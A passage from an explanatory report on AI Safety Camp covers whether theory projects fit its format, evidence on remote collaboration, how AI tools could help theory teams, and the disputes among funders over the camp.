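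Criticising a specific proposal can also fit into three months, because the team needs to find only one serious flaw, whereas a team trying to invent a training method may finish with nothing. Shortly before AISC8, Paul Bricman had tried to make a language model more rational by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. His team then used philosophy and tests to examine whether winning debates was a good stand-in for seeking the truth, and what it means for one statement to support another. AI Safety Camp reported in its summary of AISC8 that the team had uncovered fundamental problems with the original idea.

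An open-ended comparison is harder to finish. Also at AISC8, Kralisch's team compared two broad approaches to alignment, including designing AI systems that people could understand from the start. The team thought this approach was promising and that the main obstacle was the time needed to study it rigorously. That conclusion was reasonable, but the team had mostly identified work worth doing with more time.

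Leads can also use an edition as one stage of a longer project. In *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), Abram Demski wrote that he had drafted his paper on trust in 2024, the year before AISC10. The camp team learned from the draft and helped improve it. In that draft, Demski treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects were known and certain. He has since published a second paper, in which any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, and called this an incremental improvement. Demski didn't have to finish the work in 14 weeks, because he was going to continue it anyway.

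Tasks can still be unfinished months after an edition ends. Demski had hoped to publish recordings of the team's meetings, but he disliked listening to himself and found them hard to edit. By January 2026, about nine months after the edition ended, he had uploaded two.

Returning to the camp can help too. In the example above, a conceptual project that needs 20 weeks could finish in its second edition, and Kolb's work on soft optimisation continued in roughly this way. But nearly nine months pass between the end of one edition and the start of the next, and new members have to learn the background. If each of four new people needs 120 hours, the team spends 480 hours catching up before it adds anything new. A returning lead would do much better with some of the same people.

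Steiner was therefore right about newcomers with an open question and a firm deadline. His argument applies less to Demski's team, whose lead had already spent years on the slow part of the work.

### Does it matter that teams work online?

Steiner had expected participants to care whether they met in person, but they mostly didn't. If anything, they thought they would prefer to work remotely, though they hadn't tried both. Since remote projects are also cheaper and easier to organise, he considered this a strong argument for them. He admitted that it might apply mainly to machine-learning projects but thought all kinds of teams should try working through online chat and shared documents.

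Ellen was less sure about theory. In his comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, he suggested that remote editions might specialise in machine-learning engineering and that conceptual groups might work better at a physical retreat. The AISC2 participants, who had worked both online and in person, rated their ten days together much higher, though the online part was also badly organised.

#### Large studies of scientists and inventors

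Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared teams on a much larger scale in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analysing 20 million research papers published from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents. They counted a team as remote if its members were in different cities. *Nature* published the study in 2023.

To identify breakthroughs, they looked at whether later papers cited a work alone or together with the older work it had built on:

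disruption = (papers citing only the new work − papers citing both) / all papers citing either

For example, suppose 30 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 50 cite only the sources. The score is (30 − 20)/100 = 0.1. A score above zero suggests that the new work has started to replace the work it builds on. The study also used records of who did what on nearly 90,000 papers.

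| Measure | Same city | Different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Paper scores above zero, raw figures | 28% | 22% (over 600 km apart) |
| Paper scores above zero, after adjustments | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| A given scientist helps conceive the research | 63% | 51% |
| A given scientist helps perform experiments | 42% | 43% |
| Two coauthors conceive the research together | 34% | 28% |

The adjustments account for field, period, team size, experience and differences between individual authors, among other things. They shrink the gap in breakthroughs from six percentage points to less than one. The gap in who conceives the research is much larger and appears even when the same scientists switch between the two kinds of team.

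Junior researchers seem to lose the most from remote work. In same-city teams, the gap between two coauthors' citation counts made little difference to how likely they were to conceive the research together. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33 per cent for two equally cited authors to 23 per cent when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other.

This part applies best to the camp. A project lead usually chooses the research question before anyone else joins, so newcomers can easily end up checking examples for someone else's idea. Leong avoided this by letting his team choose its own projects. Demski spent many hours explaining his thinking, which at least gave his team a chance to question it.

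The figures on breakthroughs apply less well to the camp, because hardly any three-month project by newcomers will change the direction of a field, whether or not its members meet. Many of the remote scientists in the study had probably worked together in person at some point, while a camp team may never meet, so the camp's disadvantage could be larger. But few camp participants could choose a team in their own city, and their realistic alternative was often to work alone.

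#### Experiments with video calls

Scientists choose when to work with someone far away, so comparing existing teams can't fully separate the effect of distance from the reasons for collaborating. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav avoided this problem in a 2022 study in *Nature* by randomly assigning people to work in the same room or over video. They put 602 people into pairs and asked each pair to think of creative uses for a product, according to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*.

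The pairs in the same room had about one more idea on average, or 17 per cent more, according to the Daily Herald. But the video pairs were better at picking their best one.

Brucks and Levav then repeated the comparison with nearly 1,500 telecommunications engineers in five countries, who suggested new products for their company. Again, pairs who met in person came up with more creative ideas, but the ideas that pairs chose did not differ in quality.

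The researchers found no sign that people on video felt less connected to each other, but people on video did spend more time looking at their partner and less time looking around the room. Those who looked around more tended to have more ideas, perhaps because their attention wandered too. Brucks suggested turning the camera off while thinking, which a theory team could easily try.

The experiments tested pairs on tasks much shorter than a camp project. If ideas keep coming at the same rate, an online pair could produce as many as an in-person pair by talking for 17 per cent longer. A theory team also needs few ideas and spends much more of its time finding out which are wrong, and the video pairs were at least as good as the in-person pairs at choosing between ideas. The larger risk may come in the first weeks, when members are still trying to agree on what the question means, but neither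 experiment tested that stage.

#### Mathematics on a blog

The Polymath projects are good evidence that people can do serious mathematics online. In 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in large enough grids. Anyone could post a partial idea as a comment. After 37 days, Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded.

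A later Polymath project began with Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are less than 70 million apart. Using a new method from James Maynard, the group reduced that number to 246.

Both groups had precise targets, and some of the world's best mathematicians took part. People could contribute a small step without first agreeing on what the problem was. Mayer's work on factored space models had some of these advantages, because it already had its central definition. Unlike Polymath's contributors, a team trying to define agency or trust first has to agree on what the problem is, and has to do so by video call.

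#### More meetings, or better ones

AFFINE's organisers became convinced that people had their best ideas while standing around a whiteboard. When asked how strongly they would recommend the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10, and a month later they were still in touch with an average of about seven others each. Sean Herrington, who had led a team at AISC11, wrote in AFFINE's retrospective that he had never been anywhere with so many people who had interesting views on alignment.

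The organisers ran this survey themselves, and nobody ran an online version of the programme for comparison. Participants also had a month free to think, with meals provided and 19 mentors involved, so the whiteboards may explain only part of the results.

Dovetail works mostly online and tries to solve the problem by meeting more often. In its 2025 advertisement, it promised two to five meetings a week, especially early on, because the research problems take a long time to explain and live discussion often produces new ideas. Camp teams usually meet once a week. With ten hours a week each, a theory team would have time for a second meeting in the first month and could drop it once everyone understood the question.

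### What does AI change?

AI systems can now do much of the work that once took a mathematical team weeks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems. They objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a stand-in for mathematicians' real goal, understanding.

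That distinction matters a lot in agent foundations. A proof that some property "tiles" is useful only if the property captures something people want from a real AI. Speakers at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026 broadly agreed that defining the right concepts and deciding which questions matter were still jobs for humans, according to The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* (2026).

That may change soon. Plus Magazine's *ICM 2026 postcard Philadelphia* (2026) describes a lecture by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who had just announced a temporary move to Google DeepMind. He expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and to propose insightful definitions as well as proofs.

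#### Where a small team could save time

AI can save work most directly once a question is precise. During his first fellowship, Altair tried to hire contractors to write two known proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but gave up when it looked too expensive. A team could now try giving this job to an AI system. Lean would catch any mistake in the reasoning, but not a definition that didn't match what the team meant.

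AI could also help teams reject bad definitions sooner. A reader pointed out to the modularity team that its definition of a modular change failed for networks with many spare parameters. If an AI system had raised the same objection on the first day, the team could have started looking for a replacement then. Conceptual projects would still involve false starts, but these would take less time, so more projects might fit into 14 weeks.

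How much time AI could save depends on how a team spends its hours. A member might spend 70 of the 140 hours learning the background, 21 in meetings and 49 on research, with about half of the research time going to proofs. An AI that proved everything instantly would save that member only about 25 hours, while an AI tutor that halved the learning time would save 35. For newcomers, then, faster explanations might help more than faster proofs, if the explanations are right.

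Experienced theorists can already benefit from AI models. Demski told AFFINE that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, and that he now felt able to keep making progress with it. But he has spent years on these questions and can tell when an answer misses the point. AFFINE's organisers warned that it is very hard to judge intellectual work you couldn't do yourself, which is the position newcomers are in.

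#### Choosing what to work on

AI is less useful for deciding whether a project is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With only 92 pairs, the model's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent, so it may have been barely better than guessing.

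Newer models haven't solved the problem. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) examines a related skill. Six language models read research available in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, which the researchers compared with papers people published in those fields in 2026. The models often picked similar topics and methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches that people later used. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, rated the models' proposals furthest behind the human papers on chance of success.

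A proposal could score badly on such a comparison because it was ahead of its time, which is a concern for neglected theory. However, the reviewers gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models were mostly producing weak ideas rather than overlooked good ones.

A camp team that lets an AI choose its question could therefore spend three months proving things that don't matter, even if the AI helps prove them faster. It makes more sense for people to choose the question and use AI to look for flaws in their answers. If Brucks and Levav's results apply to camp teams, the team loses little by choosing the question over video.

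AI also makes a theorem weaker evidence of its authors' ability. In 2022, proving a result at the camp showed future employers that a participant could do mathematics. Now an employer can't be sure how much of the proof came from a model. Participants could show more by explaining which definitions their team rejected and why, and they would learn more about their own fit for theory by working out those reasons themselves.

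## Why have funders disagreed about the camp?

Donors who judge AI Safety Camp by its alumni tend to support it. Others look at its upcoming projects and find few they would fund. Some also distrust Ellen's judgement, because he promotes an argument that nobody can make advanced AI safe. The camp has had to appeal for money before each recent edition, and a few private donors have largely decided whether it could continue.

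### How has the camp stayed open?

The camp used to rely on grants. Ellen later recalled that in 2021 it received $85,000 from the Long Term Future Fund and $35,000 from another funder. Some of its grants came from FTX money, so after FTX collapsed, the organisers set aside $255,000 in case they had to give it back. In June 2023 they froze a year's worth of salary for three staff. Their operations coordinator had to leave, and Ellen and Linsefors ran AISC9 as volunteers.

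AI Safety Camp sought private donations for AISC10 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. The organisers wanted $58,000 for a minimal edition or $313,000 for a full one with stipends. On 24 January 2024, with about $7,000 raised, they warned on LessWrong that AISC9 might be the last camp. Donors would get their money back if the total stayed below $28,000.

AI Safety Camp reported before the next edition that donors had given $65,500 on Manifund and $7,500 elsewhere. Later in 2024, Ellen announced that the organisers had found money for their back pay and for salaries at AISC10, but did not say where it came from. The $73,000 in private donations could have covered less than two fifths of AISC10's $189,000 cost, but it came when the organisers could no longer afford to work unpaid.

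The organisers gave donors four targets for AISC11. They could support ten projects outside a full edition with $15,000, or run the edition itself with $40,000. A total of $70,000 would also pay for a third organiser, and $300,000 would add stipends. In January 2025, AI Safety Camp had raised only $6,000 and said the organisers might move on to other work. The first 19 gifts eventually came to exactly $40,000, with four fifths of that coming from two of them.

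A larger grant followed, but the evaluators disagreed about it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for the camp, of which $110,000 would only match other people's donations. Of the fund's three groups of evaluators, only the three-person "freedom" group recommended money for the camp. The six-person main group and the "fairness" group recommended none. By contrast, all of the $289,000 for MATS came from the main group.

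Two of the three freedom evaluators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had publicly praised the camp. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had written that it was by all accounts "the gold standard for this type of thing" and that he would start there if he were going to back a talent funnel. Watson had developed her own projects at the camp over several editions. They may well have been right, but the grant doesn't show that the camp had won over sceptics, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund designs its process to favour applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about.

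The match ran until 31 March 2026. Donors had already given AI Safety Camp $20,000 towards it when the AISC12 appeal opened on Manifund. The appeal then raised $40,000 from one gift and $290 from four others. In March, AI Safety Camp still had $50,000 of the match to claim, and Manifund lists no large gift after that.

The table uses the donations listed on Ellen's Manifund profile, including a few that arrived after each main appeal.

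| Edition | Amount sought for the full plan | Raised on Manifund | Largest gift | Share from largest gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC10 | $313,000 | $68,500 | $15,000 | 22% |
| AISC11 | $300,000 | $45,200 | $20,000 | 44% |
| AISC12 | $90,000, before matching | $40,300 | $40,000 | 99% |

AISC12 is going ahead, but a single donor's decision made most of the difference.

### Did the projects get worse?

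Oliver Habryka considered the 2023 camp, AISC8, for the Long Term Future Fund and recommended against funding it. He explained in early 2024 that he was unexcited by almost all the research directions and the people leading them. He had thought about funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

Habryka still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp, but he wasn't willing to rely on that record because the new leads seemed much weaker to him and the camp now depended on them more. This worry is reasonable, since most of the alumni successes donors knew about came from editions with a different format.

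Bushnaq had a better impression of the new format. He looked briefly at the AISC9 projects and thought they were no worse on average than those at AISC6, which surprised him because established mentors hadn't proposed the AISC9 projects. However, he and Habryka were judging different editions, and both judged plans rather than results.

The results from AISC8 don't resolve the disagreement either. A funder who had backed only the policy project that later won large grants would have done well, but that project's success is weak evidence of the quality of the other 13 projects.

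Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thought there was more than a 30 per cent chance that funders had a good reason to refuse. He noted that all but two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2021 or earlier. Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers. At the earlier rate of six papers in four years, one would expect three in the next two years, with about a 42 per cent chance of two or fewer, so the list is weak evidence of a decline.

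Ellen and Linsefors also objected to judging the camp as a research lab. They argued that it trains newcomers and that the papers listed were only the direct output of its projects. Linsefors pointed out that alumni had published much more since. Kwa agreed that later research would be a better measure but didn't have time to count it. He still valued peer review as a basic check that work was new, clear and good enough.

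#### A comparison with one theory project

Kwa assessed one theoretical result, the AISC8 report on soft optimisation, which cited one of his posts. He thought the report was slightly below his post in quality and volume. His post had taken nine person-weeks, and he estimated that the camp team had spent 24, plus some of Gillen's time.

A team member thought 12 to 15 person-weeks was more accurate. The members were beginners who had spent much of that time learning, and the one who gave this estimate had found part-time work difficult. By that estimate, the team took between a third and two thirds longer than Kwa. That is a modest amount of extra time for training several people if the report was nearly as good as his post. But Kwa said his post wasn't quite good enough to publish, and that he too had started without training in probability or statistics.

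### Should donors compare the camp with MATS?

Kwa argued that MATS had improved and gained prestige, and that other strong candidates went straight to jobs at AI companies. He expected the camp to attract weaker applicants and so make poor use of its mentors' time.

Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but said this was deliberate. MATS tries to match the best applicants with the best mentors, which leaves out hundreds of people who could still benefit from guidance. Some camp participants later get into MATS, so the camp can help people before a more selective programme accepts them.

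The camp also costs much less than MATS. One AISC6 participant thought MATS had done more for them, but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. AISC10's 32 projects cost an average of about $5,900 each, while a single MATS fellow receives $15,000 in stipends over 12 weeks, not counting computing, staff or offices. The camp could therefore be much less useful per person and still be worth funding, as Arb's estimates of the cost per new researcher also suggest.

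The organisers replied that the camp doesn't compete for mentors. Anyone with a suitable plan can apply to lead a project, including people whom MATS would never invite as mentors, and leads join because they want help with their own work. This answer is less convincing for theory, since few people could have taken Demski's place at AISC10. A theory project with a less experienced lead doesn't take up the time of these few researchers, but its members may have nobody to tell them that their question is confused.

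Alumni have been the camp's strongest supporters. When Bushnaq defended it in 2024, he thought that four of the six people on his interpretability team at Apollo had attended, and that no other programme could realistically replace it. He told the camp's other donors in the AISC11 appeal that the usual funders had repeatedly been wrong about the camp.

His colleagues' careers are better evidence than general praise, but people who left the field are much less likely to join a fundraising discussion. Linsefors mentioned one recent participant who regretted taking part and would have learned more doing something else.

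### Why did Landry's argument become an issue for donors?

Kwa also asked why Ellen kept posting material that other readers had called crankery, much of it about Landry's argument that nobody can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. Kwa thought this mattered because so many camp projects were conceptual, and without experiments it is hard to tell a promising direction from a useless one. An organiser who couldn't recognise bad theory might approve it.

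Kwa put the chance that Landry's writing was crankery at over 90 per cent. He admitted that he didn't understand the argument and was relying partly on what others thought of it.

Ellen replied that people in the AI safety community were judging an outsider's work quickly and on surface impressions. Anders Sandberg had already discussed the argument for six hours, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Landry's project a grant. Ellen also told Kwa that even if the reasoning was 95 per cent likely to be unsound, discovering that it was sound would be very valuable, because people could stop trying to align AGI and concentrate on preventing it.

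If 5 per cent is realistic, that last point would justify some effort to check the argument. But the figure can't be derived from Kwa's estimate, since a competent argument can still be wrong. Kwa thought that if alignment was impossible, it was probably for a completely different reason. Ellen objected to judging the argument by its reputation, but a grant and a respected researcher's interest are also evidence of reputation.

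Ellen conceded that he had shared some posts before they were clear enough. Putting the argument into standard mathematics was a better response to the critics, and the AISC10 hashiness team started this work but did not reach a proof.

This seems to have had limited effect on other teams. Linsefors said that she and Ellen accepted projects independently, that most projects were hers, and that she thought alignment was probably possible. Bushnaq recalled Ellen posting similar material during AISC6, but still found that camp excellent. Kralisch has since taken over Linsefors's part in selecting projects, so Ellen still doesn't decide alone which alignment theories get a team.

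### What has this meant for theory?

Linsefors thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment. She wanted people to follow their own ideas rather than have organisers choose for them. This approach helps unusual theoretical projects get a place, but it also produces the kind of list of projects that Habryka disliked.

The organisers have been unwilling to change their list to please a funder. Ellen said he had heard that another training organisation had to adopt research topics preferred by staff at Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety. He and Linsefors would not do the same. He gave other reasons why the camp had no money from Open Philanthropy, including a poor fit with its grant programmes and his public criticism of it for supporting AI companies.

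Funders who reject the camp may still value theory. The main group of evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $108,000 for research led by John Wentworth, the modularity team's mentor, and $43,000 for technical research at AFFINE. A funder who values agent foundations can pay established theorists directly, so the camp has to show that newcomers' theory, or the training they get from doing it, is also worth funding.

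#### Ellen's and Kralisch's priorities

Ellen's own priority is to slow AI development. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, he wrote that he accepts well-scoped projects that would "robustly help pause/stop AI". Before AISC11, he told AI Safety Camp's donors that he was most excited about the prospect of more such projects. These projects then doubled from five to ten, while theoretical projects fell from seven to four.

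The growth in stop/pause projects probably didn't cause that fall, since projects don't compete for places. Kralisch rejected 39 per cent of the proposals he reviewed for AISC11, whereas the organisers had rejected a fifth of those outside Ellen's area at AISC9. Stricter selection may have removed some theoretical projects, or fewer theorists may have applied.

Ellen's priority doesn't exclude theory either, since a proof that AGI is uncontrollable would support his case for stopping it. He worries about projects that assume large AI systems are simple to make safe, but few people in agent foundations assume this.

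The stop/pause work can still reduce funding for theorists. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, made a small donation for AISC11 but hesitated to give more because he didn't know the camp well, wondered why other donors were reluctant, and disliked the polarisation he associated with the stop/pause agenda. A donor like Chen can now earmark $5,000 or more for a particular area. However, of the first $20,000 that AI Safety Camp raised towards the match, donors earmarked $15,000 for stop/pause projects and gave the other $5,000 without conditions.

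#### Money for longer projects

Theorists would benefit most from the top tier of the AISC12 appeal. AI Safety Camp said the first $126,000 would cover the edition's basic costs. Money above that, up to $180,000, would pay for the longer planning it wanted for recurring research agendas. These figures apparently include matched money, since $180,000 is exactly twice the Manifund goal.

The Manifund donations and their match come to about $80,600. The earlier $20,000 and its match bring the total to about $120,600, still less than the basic costs. Unless the organisers found money elsewhere, they could not afford the longer runway. A lead who finishes AISC12 with an incomplete definition may again have to wait for a successful appeal before planning a second attempt.

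Outside support for such a lead has also become less certain. By August 2026 the managers of the Long Term Future Fund had decided to close it. The fund had supplied about 90% of the recorded follow-on money for theoretical projects from remote editions, mostly for work on modularity. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, has launched a new fund, but theorists will have to make their case again to its managers.
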